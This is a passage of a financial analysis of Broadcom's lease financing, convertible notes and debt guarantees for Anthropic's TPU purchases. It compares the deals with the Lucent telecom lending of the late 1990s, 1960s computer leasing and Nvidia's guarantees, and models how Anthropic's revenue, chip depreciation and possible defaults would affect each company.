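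None of this shows what demand will be in 2030, when Anthropic will still owe rent on chips it leased in 2027. Scarcity in 2026 is much stronger evidence of demand in the first year or two of a five-year lease than in the later years.

### Do investors treat it as ordinary revenue?

This is the critics' weakest premise, because investors have reacted to nearly every one of these deals. Ehsan reports that Broadcom's shares fell 2.15% to $343.64 on the day Reuters reported the notes. Broadcom has about 4.7 billion shares, so the fall took roughly $35 billion off its market value, not far short of the most it could lend under the agreement. Other news may have contributed. Sirois (2026), in *Here's Why I'm Buying Broadcom Even As Concerns About Circular Financing*, blames the fall on fears of circular financing and considers the lower price a chance to buy more.

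Lenders reacted to Nvidia's deals too. In July 2026 reports emerged that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion of computing capacity for OpenAI. The annual price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default for five years then rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, according to a note by Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial that Gerut quotes. Nvidia's market value also fell by $250 billion.

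Investors may have noticed the risk and still misjudged its size, because they can't see several of the notes' conversion prices or the chips' resale value. They could be overestimating the risk or underestimating it.

### Lucent and Nortel

Critics most often compare these deals with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. *Circular Financing*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2025), compares Nvidia's customer financing with that of Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment during the boom.

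A 1996 law opened local telephone markets in the United States to competition, and dozens of start-ups raised money to build networks. Many had little revenue, so equipment makers lent them the money to buy equipment. By September 2000 Lucent had committed up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, about a quarter of its annual revenue, although customers had not drawn all of it. Its Canadian rival Nortel had committed about $3 billion.

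When investors stopped funding the start-ups, many went bankrupt within about two years. Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 financial year alone, but lost orders hurt it more. Its revenue fell from about $21 billion that year to about $12 billion the next, as failed customers stopped buying and surviving ones found they had too much equipment. Nortel lost $27 billion in 2001, mostly because it wrote down the value of companies it had bought at boom prices, so customer loans account for only a small part of that loss.

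Lucent's dealings with one customer, Winstar, are an example of a supplier inflating demand. Lucent agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. After Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, a judge found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before it was needed, and some that Winstar didn't need at all, so that Lucent could meet its revenue targets. An appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return about $188 million, plus interest.

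Suppliers today are also matching each other's credit, as Goldberg says of Broadcom and Nvidia, and their customers also need investors to keep providing money. If investors lost confidence, suppliers would face both unpaid debts and cancelled orders.

The biggest difference is that much of the fibre telecom companies laid went unused for years, whereas AI labs have been short of chips. No report suggests that Anthropic is storing TPUs it doesn't need. Anthropic is also far larger than Winstar ever was, with real sales and a lot of cash.

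Two other differences make the AI deals riskier. Lucent lent to many small companies, which could fail one at a time, while Broadcom's support is concentrated on one customer and may soon extend to a second. The fibre was also still useful when demand caught up years later, whereas a TPU from 2027 will probably be worth very little after a similar wait.

Burry prefers a comparison with Cisco, another equipment maker of the period. Cisco's shares fell 80% and took 20 years to recover, according to the Miami Herald. The company survived the crash and kept growing, so a supplier with a sound business can still be a terrible investment for anyone who buys at the top.

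### Computer leasing in the 1960s

Burry also contends that AI chips become obsolete in two to three years and that companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost over a longer period, Dubach reports. Nvidia replied that customers still make heavy use of its A100 chips from 2020, which supports the usual depreciation period of four to six years.

The computer-leasing companies of the 1960s made the kind of mistake Burry fears. IBM rented out most of its computers. Independent firms bought IBM's System/360 machines and rented them for less than IBM charged, assuming the machines would last much longer than IBM expected. Suppose a firm bought a computer for $100 and collected $20 a year in rent. If it expected the machine to last ten years, it recorded a cost of $10 a year and a profit of $10. If it expected five years, it recorded a cost of $20 a year and no profit. The firms' profits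 and share prices depended heavily on that guess.

In 1970 IBM announced the System/370. Customers wanted the new machines, rents on the old ones fell, and several leasing companies took large losses.

A similar episode followed in the late 1970s, this time involving insurers. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London had promised to compensate leasing firms if customers ended their leases early. When IBM brought out better machines, many customers did so, and the underwriters lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Their promise resembled Broadcom's residual value support, because in both cases someone other than the owner agreed to bear the loss on ageing computers.

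The main weakness of those leases was that customers in the 1960s and 1970s could often return a computer after a short time. Anthropic has promised to pay rent for five years, even if a much better chip appears in the second. A better chip would therefore hurt the vehicles' lenders only if Anthropic defaulted, but their losses might then be large because the old chips would be worth less.

Unlike the Lloyd's underwriters, who had no control over when IBM launched a new machine, Broadcom helps design each new TPU. Each one lowers the value of the chips Broadcom has promised to support, so its promise gets riskier when its main business goes well. It can hardly slow down, because Google and Anthropic would then struggle to compete with Nvidia.

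### Nvidia's investments and guarantees

Nvidia finances its customers on a larger scale than Broadcom does. By August 2026, Nvidia had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs, Gerut reports. Announced investments can take a long time to complete. Nvidia's September 2025 plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was still unsigned that December, Fortune (2025) reported.

Nvidia's guarantees are now the bigger commitment, reaching $118 billion in November, up $9.5 billion in a quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that supports one project, the PORTS-Pike campus that SB Energy is building in Ohio for OpenAI. Nvidia is guaranteeing payments for the land, power and building shells. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and the campus will hold only Nvidia's systems, with limited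 exceptions, according to Nvidia's commentary as quoted by Jon Peddie Research.

Broadcom guarantees debt on the chips themselves, so its support leads directly to a sale. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee doesn't pay for any Nvidia chips, but it helps create a building that has to be filled with them. Someone still has to find the money for those chips, which gives an outside lender more opportunity to refuse.

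The $118 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio guarantee grows as construction proceeds. Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive in November, said it applies only once the financing, land, power and chip orders are under way. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) says she had reportedly cut the guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion.

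Nvidia also supports neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. It promises to pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity, which reassures the banks, and in return takes a cut of the rental income above that level. "We get paid twice," Kress said, once for the hardware and once from the rent. If too few customers turned up in a slump, Nvidia would be paying to rent chips it had sold, and its earlier revenue from those chips would have depended partly on its own promise to pay. This arrangement is more circular than anything in Broadcom's published agreements with Anthropic.

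| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, November 2026 | Broadcom, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for customers, at most | $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees | $118 billion of guarantees, nearly $50 billion of investments | $42 billion of notes, $72.5 billion of guarantees |
| Annual revenue | About $34 billion | About $463 billion | About $139 billion |
| Support as a share of revenue | 24% | 36% | 82% |

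The revenue figure for each chip company is four times its revenue for a recent quarter. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for August to October, and Broadcom's figure uses its own forecast for roughly the same period. The comparison is rough because Broadcom is unlikely to reach all its maximums at once and Nvidia's total leaves out some of its commitments to neoclouds. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a much larger figure for those commitments, probably because it counts more kinds.

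Even so, the table supports The Information's judgement in June that Broadcom's support for the first vehicle was a bigger gamble than Nvidia's similar deals because Broadcom has less money. Nvidia earned a profit of $64.9 billion in its latest quarter, while Broadcom generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to early August. Nvidia also depends less on the customers it helps. Kress estimated that the leading labs would provide about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, though she expected their share of its business to reach about a quarter in 2027.

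In November Kress said Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help. Nvidia has not yet shown much restraint. Its guarantees outside Ohio rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in the latest quarter. If Nvidia does cut back, Broadcom will have less need to match it, and the critics' claim that supplier lending inflates demand will get a fairer test. If the labs keep ordering as many chips with less help from suppliers, that will show that the credit wasn't holding demand up.

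## What the two companies risk by depending on each other

Broadcom now depends on Anthropic's rent payments almost as much as Anthropic depends on the chips, but real demand for Claude in 2026 does not guarantee that Anthropic can make those payments in 2030.

### Anthropic's revenue and its rent

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it in the third quarter. The quarterly figures come from Rijo and from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and are unaudited, as interim accounts usually are.

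| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the quarter before | – | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year. The Broadcom lease averages about $25 billion a year, or 37% of that. Anthropic's latest published run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year, is slightly lower, at $65 billion for the end of July, according to TNW. Anthropic left a blank for the October figure in its November 2 amendment.

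The third-quarter loss makes the business look weaker than it was because it includes a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which required no cash that quarter. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin is a better guide to whether the company can pay rent because it excludes both the charge and stock-based pay. By that measure, Anthropic earned about $2.5 billion in the quarter.

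Anthropic's operations also produced cash for the first time in the first half of 2026. They brought in $3.9 billion, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

Savings elsewhere will offset part of the Broadcom rent. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. If the leased TPUs replaced all of it, the saving would cover about 80% of the average quarterly rent of $6.3 billion.

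Anthropic's other spending commitments are the harder problem. Its computing and infrastructure commitments average more than $110 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, well above its current revenue. If Anthropic can spend 65% of its revenue on computing and needs the rest for staff, other costs and some profit, it would need about $170 billion of revenue a year, 2.5 times the third-quarter pace. It would reach that level in less than three quarters if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, in two and a half years at 10%, and in nearly five years at 5%.

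Anthropic's growth could slow quickly if customers cut their use of Claude, which they can do much faster than Anthropic can cut its rent. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, so enforcing those policies reduces its sales. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

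However, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30. The November share sales added $117.6 billion before fees, for a total of about $264 billion.

Anthropic's money would last for years even if its revenue stopped growing. Suppose revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, while commitments cost $110 billion a year and everything else cost $25 billion (an invented figure). Anthropic would be short by $67 billion a year and would run out of money after almost four years. It could last longer by cancelling the contracts that allow cancellation. A default in 2027 therefore looks unlikely, but Anthropic's ability to pay in the later years of a five-year lease is much less certain.

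### The $42 billion loss in 2025

Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was almost $42 billion, about five times the $8.3 billion it lost in 2024, TNW reports. The loss is unrelated to the $42 billion limit on Broadcom's notes, which the companies agreed to in March 2026.

Most of Anthropic's 2025 net loss was probably non-cash. Its operating loss in the first half of the year was $2.1 billion. Even if the second-half operating loss was four times as large, the full-year operating loss would be $10.5 billion, a quarter of the net loss.

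The most likely cause of the rest is the older convertible notes that Anthropic issued to Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that Amazon had invested $8.0 billion in these notes from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic records any rise in their value as a loss. For example, suppose a $100 note converts into ten shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $50, the note is worth $500 and Anthropic records a $400 loss, even though it has paid out no money.

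Private investors roughly tripled Anthropic's valuation between March and September 2025, from $61.5 billion to $183 billion, so a large charge of this kind would not be surprising. In the first half of 2026, changes in the value of convertible notes caused $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss, or 90%. If the share was the same in 2025, about $38 billion of that year's loss was non-cash.

A lender worried about whether the rent will be paid can largely ignore these charges, which grow when investors value the company more highly. The operating loss and cash flow are much more useful.

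### Broadcom's promises and its means

Broadcom has promised at most $72.5 billion to support the two special-purpose vehicles, with $29 billion for the June deal and about $43.5 billion for the October one. Bloomberg reported in August that bond traders were weighing about $70 billion of such backstops from AI companies, according to TNW, and Broadcom alone has now promised slightly more than that.

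In its most recently reported quarter, which ended on August 2, Broadcom generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment. At that pace, it would take a little over five quarters to generate the maximum of $72.5 billion. In May it had $19.6 billion of cash and $66.7 billion of debt, so it could not pay anything close to the maximum from cash on hand.

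The limits on Broadcom's three promises, including the $42 billion of notes, add up to $114.5 billion. The promises are separate, so this total doesn't count any of them twice, but it is misleading because Broadcom is unlikely to reach all the limits at the same time. Its support shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, while the notes grow as Anthropic puts off paying it.

The table shows how this could work if all the chips arrived on one day, the vehicles repaid their debt in equal instalments over five years, and Anthropic issued $2.1 billion of notes every quarter.

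| End of year | June support | October support | Notes with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $29.0 billion | $43.5 billion | $0 | $72.5 billion |
| 1 | $24.6 billion | $35.8 billion | $8.7 billion | $69.1 billion |
| 2 | $19.0 billion | $27.6 billion | $18.2 billion | $64.8 billion |
| 3 | $13.0 billion | $19.0 billion | $28.6 billion | $60.6 billion |
| 4 | $6.7 billion | $9.8 billion | $39.9 billion | $56.4 billion |
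| 5 | $0 | $0 | $52.3 billion | $52.3 billion |

Broadcom's total exposure falls slowly because the notes replace its guarantees as those fall to zero. In practice, the June chips are arriving first, so the two guarantees should overlap less than this.

Anthropic could raise the total by paying its entire quarterly fees with notes. It would then owe Broadcom about $45 billion before the end of the second year, and the total would pass $90 billion. This is possible only if Broadcom remains the lessor for most of the $125.2 billion lease. If the October vehicle has taken over its share of the lease, Anthropic owes Broadcom only about $2.5 billion a quarter and would need more than four years to use up the notes.

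Some other figures should stay out of the sum:

- **The vehicles' own debt.** The $35 billion and $63 billion already include the debt that Broadcom supports.
- **Rent that Anthropic still owes.** If Anthropic pays a fee with a note, the note replaces that part of the rent.
- **Broadcom's purchase commitments.** The $128.1 billion it had promised suppliers in May covers parts for all its customers, including racks that the vehicles will buy. Before a rack is delivered, Broadcom risks being left with parts it can't sell. Afterwards, its risk is the guarantee.

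Broadcom's possible losses include what it paid for its Anthropic shares, but Anthropic's November announcement does not break down the $26.0 billion private sale by buyer.

In October, Wall Street analysts saw the new guarantee as a limited risk and thought the shares had plenty of room to rise, 김 (2026) reported in *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다"*. KSL reports that Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but still warned about doing several such deals in a short time.

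Moody's has the better argument. The June guarantee, the October guarantee and the notes all depend on the same customer, so a second deal does not spread the risk of the first. An analyst can still reasonably call one guarantee small compared with Broadcom's profits.

A weaker Broadcom would also be a problem for Anthropic. According to TNW, Broadcom's support gave the senior debt in the June deal its investment-grade ratings. If agencies lowered Broadcom's own rating, its support would be worth less to lenders, and the next financing vehicle for Anthropic would probably have to pay more interest.

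### Anthropic's place in Broadcom's forecasts

Broadcom forecasts AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, according to KSL. The 2027 financial year is already under way, because Broadcom's financial years begin around the start of November. In March, Hock Tan had said only that the 2027 figure would exceed $100 billion.

KSL also reports that Anthropic will probably be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. Mizuho's estimate of $42 billion in revenue from Anthropic that year is about 37% of the forecast for AI chips. The comparison is approximate because Mizuho may have meant the calendar year.

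The 2028 forecast depends even more on financing. If Anthropic's share stayed at 37%, Broadcom would have to sell it about $84 billion of chips that year to meet the forecast, more than the whole October vehicle can borrow. Anthropic could pay for some of the chips with its own cash or with loans that don't need a guarantee. If another vehicle borrowed the full amount and Broadcom guaranteed the same 69% of the debt, Broadcom would take on another $58 billion of guarantees.

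Broadcom could also reach $230 billion by selling more to other companies. It designs chips for Google and Meta, which can pay out of their own large profits. OpenAI's orders would help too, but Broadcom would then depend on two AI labs that compete for the same customers.

A forecast this ambitious gives Broadcom a reason to keep lending. If it refused to support Anthropic's next vehicle, it might have to lower the forecast, and its shares would probably fall. Anthropic can use this in negotiations.

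### The "potential conflicts of interest"

Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as hardware supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could limit how much capacity Anthropic can get, KSL reports. Anthropic declined to comment, and Broadcom did not comment.

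A supplier that raises prices usually has to worry that the customer will run short of money, but Broadcom can lend Anthropic the amount of the increase and earn interest on it. If Broadcom charged an extra $1 billion in rent and Anthropic paid with notes, the debt would grow to $1.56 billion over five years. Outsiders would struggle to detect the increase because Anthropic redacted the price of a pod in the published contracts.

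Broadcom also has to divide scarce production among its customers. Suppose TSMC could make only 80% of the chips that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had ordered. A supplier with no loans outstanding might cut every order by a fifth. But Anthropic can't be sure whether Broadcom would put it last, because Google pays cash while Anthropic may pay with notes, or first, because Anthropic needs chips to earn the money it owes.

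The credit arrangement could weaken Anthropic's position most in a dispute. A customer with faulty racks would normally withhold some rent until the supplier fixed them. This would be much riskier for Anthropic, because a missed payment could make much of its remaining rent due at once and stop it from using the notes. It might therefore have to pay before the dispute was resolved. The contracts may allow it to withhold payment in a genuine dispute, as some leases do, but nothing published about this lease mentions such a clause.

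Broadcom's Class N shares give it little extra power because they generally carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company will generally elect most of the directors. Broadcom's influence comes from the lease, the notes and its control over future deliveries.

Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in the risk section of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. So the warning doesn't indicate that Broadcom has treated Anthropic badly, and no published report suggests that it has.

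Anthropic has protection of its own. Broadcom would have to pay lenders if Anthropic failed, so it has a strong reason not to press Anthropic too hard. Anthropic also has enough cash to pay the rent without notes, and it can move some work to Amazon's, Nvidia's or AMD's chips. But it can't quickly replace 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, and it would still owe rent on its existing TPUs while it looked for alternatives.

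### A default on the October lease

Suppose the October vehicle had borrowed the full $63 billion and received all its chips, and Anthropic stopped paying before the vehicle had repaid anything. The vehicle would owe $43.5 billion to its first-lien lenders and $19.5 billion to its second-lien lenders. Who loses money would depend on what the chips are worth. The 30% and 80% below are assumed figures for a bad sale and a good one.

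| | Chips sell for 30% of the debt | Chips sell for 80% of the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds | $18.9 billion | $50.4 billion |
| First-lien lenders get from the sale | $18.9 billion | $43.5 billion |
| Broadcom pays them | $24.6 billion | $0 |
| Second-lien lenders get | $0 | $6.9 billion |
| Second-lien lenders lose | $19.5 billion | $12.6 billion |

The first-lien lenders get all their money back in both cases, as long as Broadcom can pay. The second-lien lenders lose almost two-thirds of theirs even in the good sale.

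Some reports give smaller figures, $42 billion of first-lien and $18 billion of second-lien debt. With those figures, Broadcom would pay $24.0 billion in the bad sale instead of $24.6 billion.

The timing of a default matters much more. Anthropic is very unlikely to default before paying any rent, especially with more than $200 billion available. A later default would leave less debt to repay, but the chips would also be older.

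### How fast the chips lose value

Estimates of how long AI equipment lasts range from two to three years (Michael Burry) to six years (CoreWeave). In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half.

These are accounting estimates, and a buyer of used chips might pay much more or less. Rental prices better reflect what the market will pay. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023, when the chips were very scarce. Two years later they were widely available for less than $3 an hour, a fall of more than 60%, even though the chips still worked. But a shortage can hold prices up, as the high cost of Anthropic's short-term computing in 2026 shows.

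TPUs are harder to value because Google has mostly kept them in its own data centres and rented them out, so there is no large resale market to provide prices.

The next table therefore compares three assumptions about the chips' resale value. In the first, the chips lose value evenly over six years. In the second, they lose value at the same rate but sell for half of what they are worth, because the vehicle has to find buyers for a huge number of racks quickly. In the third, they lose all their value over three years, the longer of Burry's estimates. In all three cases, the chips cost $60 billion and all arrive on one day. The lease amount, of which Broadcom supports 72.5%, falls like the balance of a 6% loan with equal quarterly payments.

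| Anthropic defaults after | Broadcom pays nothing if chips keep at least | Six-year life | Six-year life, sold at half value | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% of their price | $0 | $10.8 billion | $0 |
| 2 years | 46% | $0 | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 3 years | 32% | $0 | $4.0 billion | $19.0 billion |
| 4 years | 16% | $0 | $0 | $9.8 billion |

If the six-year estimate is right and the vehicle can sell the chips at a fair price, Broadcom never pays anything, because Anthropic's rent reduces the debt faster than the chips lose value. This is presumably why Broadcom thinks it is unlikely to have to pay.

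Assuming the chips have a three-year life, Broadcom does worst if Anthropic defaults at the end of the third year, when the chips are worthless but Broadcom still supports $19.0 billion of debt. By the fourth year, Anthropic has paid off half of that. A forced sale costs the most early on, when more debt remains.

As with OpenAI's chips, the price would also depend on the cause of the default. In an industry-wide slump, the half-value column is probably more realistic, and even that may be too high.

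### If Anthropic stopped paying everyone

A company that can't pay one large lease can rarely pay the others, so Broadcom would probably face all its losses from Anthropic at once. If Anthropic stopped paying two years in and the racks sold for a third of what they cost, Broadcom might have to pay about $7 billion for the June vehicle and $7.6 billion for the October one. In the equal-notes example, Anthropic would also owe Broadcom $18.2 billion. If Broadcom recovered none of that, its total loss would be about $33 billion.

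Broadcom could survive this. It would need only about $15 billion in cash to pay the lenders, because the unpaid notes are money it never received, and it generated almost that much cash in one quarter of 2026. It would also still have a large software business and other chip customers.

Lost orders would probably cost Broadcom more over time. If Mizuho's estimate is right, Anthropic's orders for 2027 alone are worth more than the $33 billion, though only part of that revenue is profit. Broadcom would also have parts on order for chips that no longer had a buyer, and its other AI customers might be in trouble at the same time.

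Anthropic would be in a far worse position because it could lose the chips that earn the money to pay its debts. For that reason both companies would probably try to avoid a sale. If Broadcom has the same right as in the June deal, it could take over the October lease and let Anthropic keep using the racks at a lower rent. Broadcom might do better by accepting half the rent than by selling the racks for a third of their cost.
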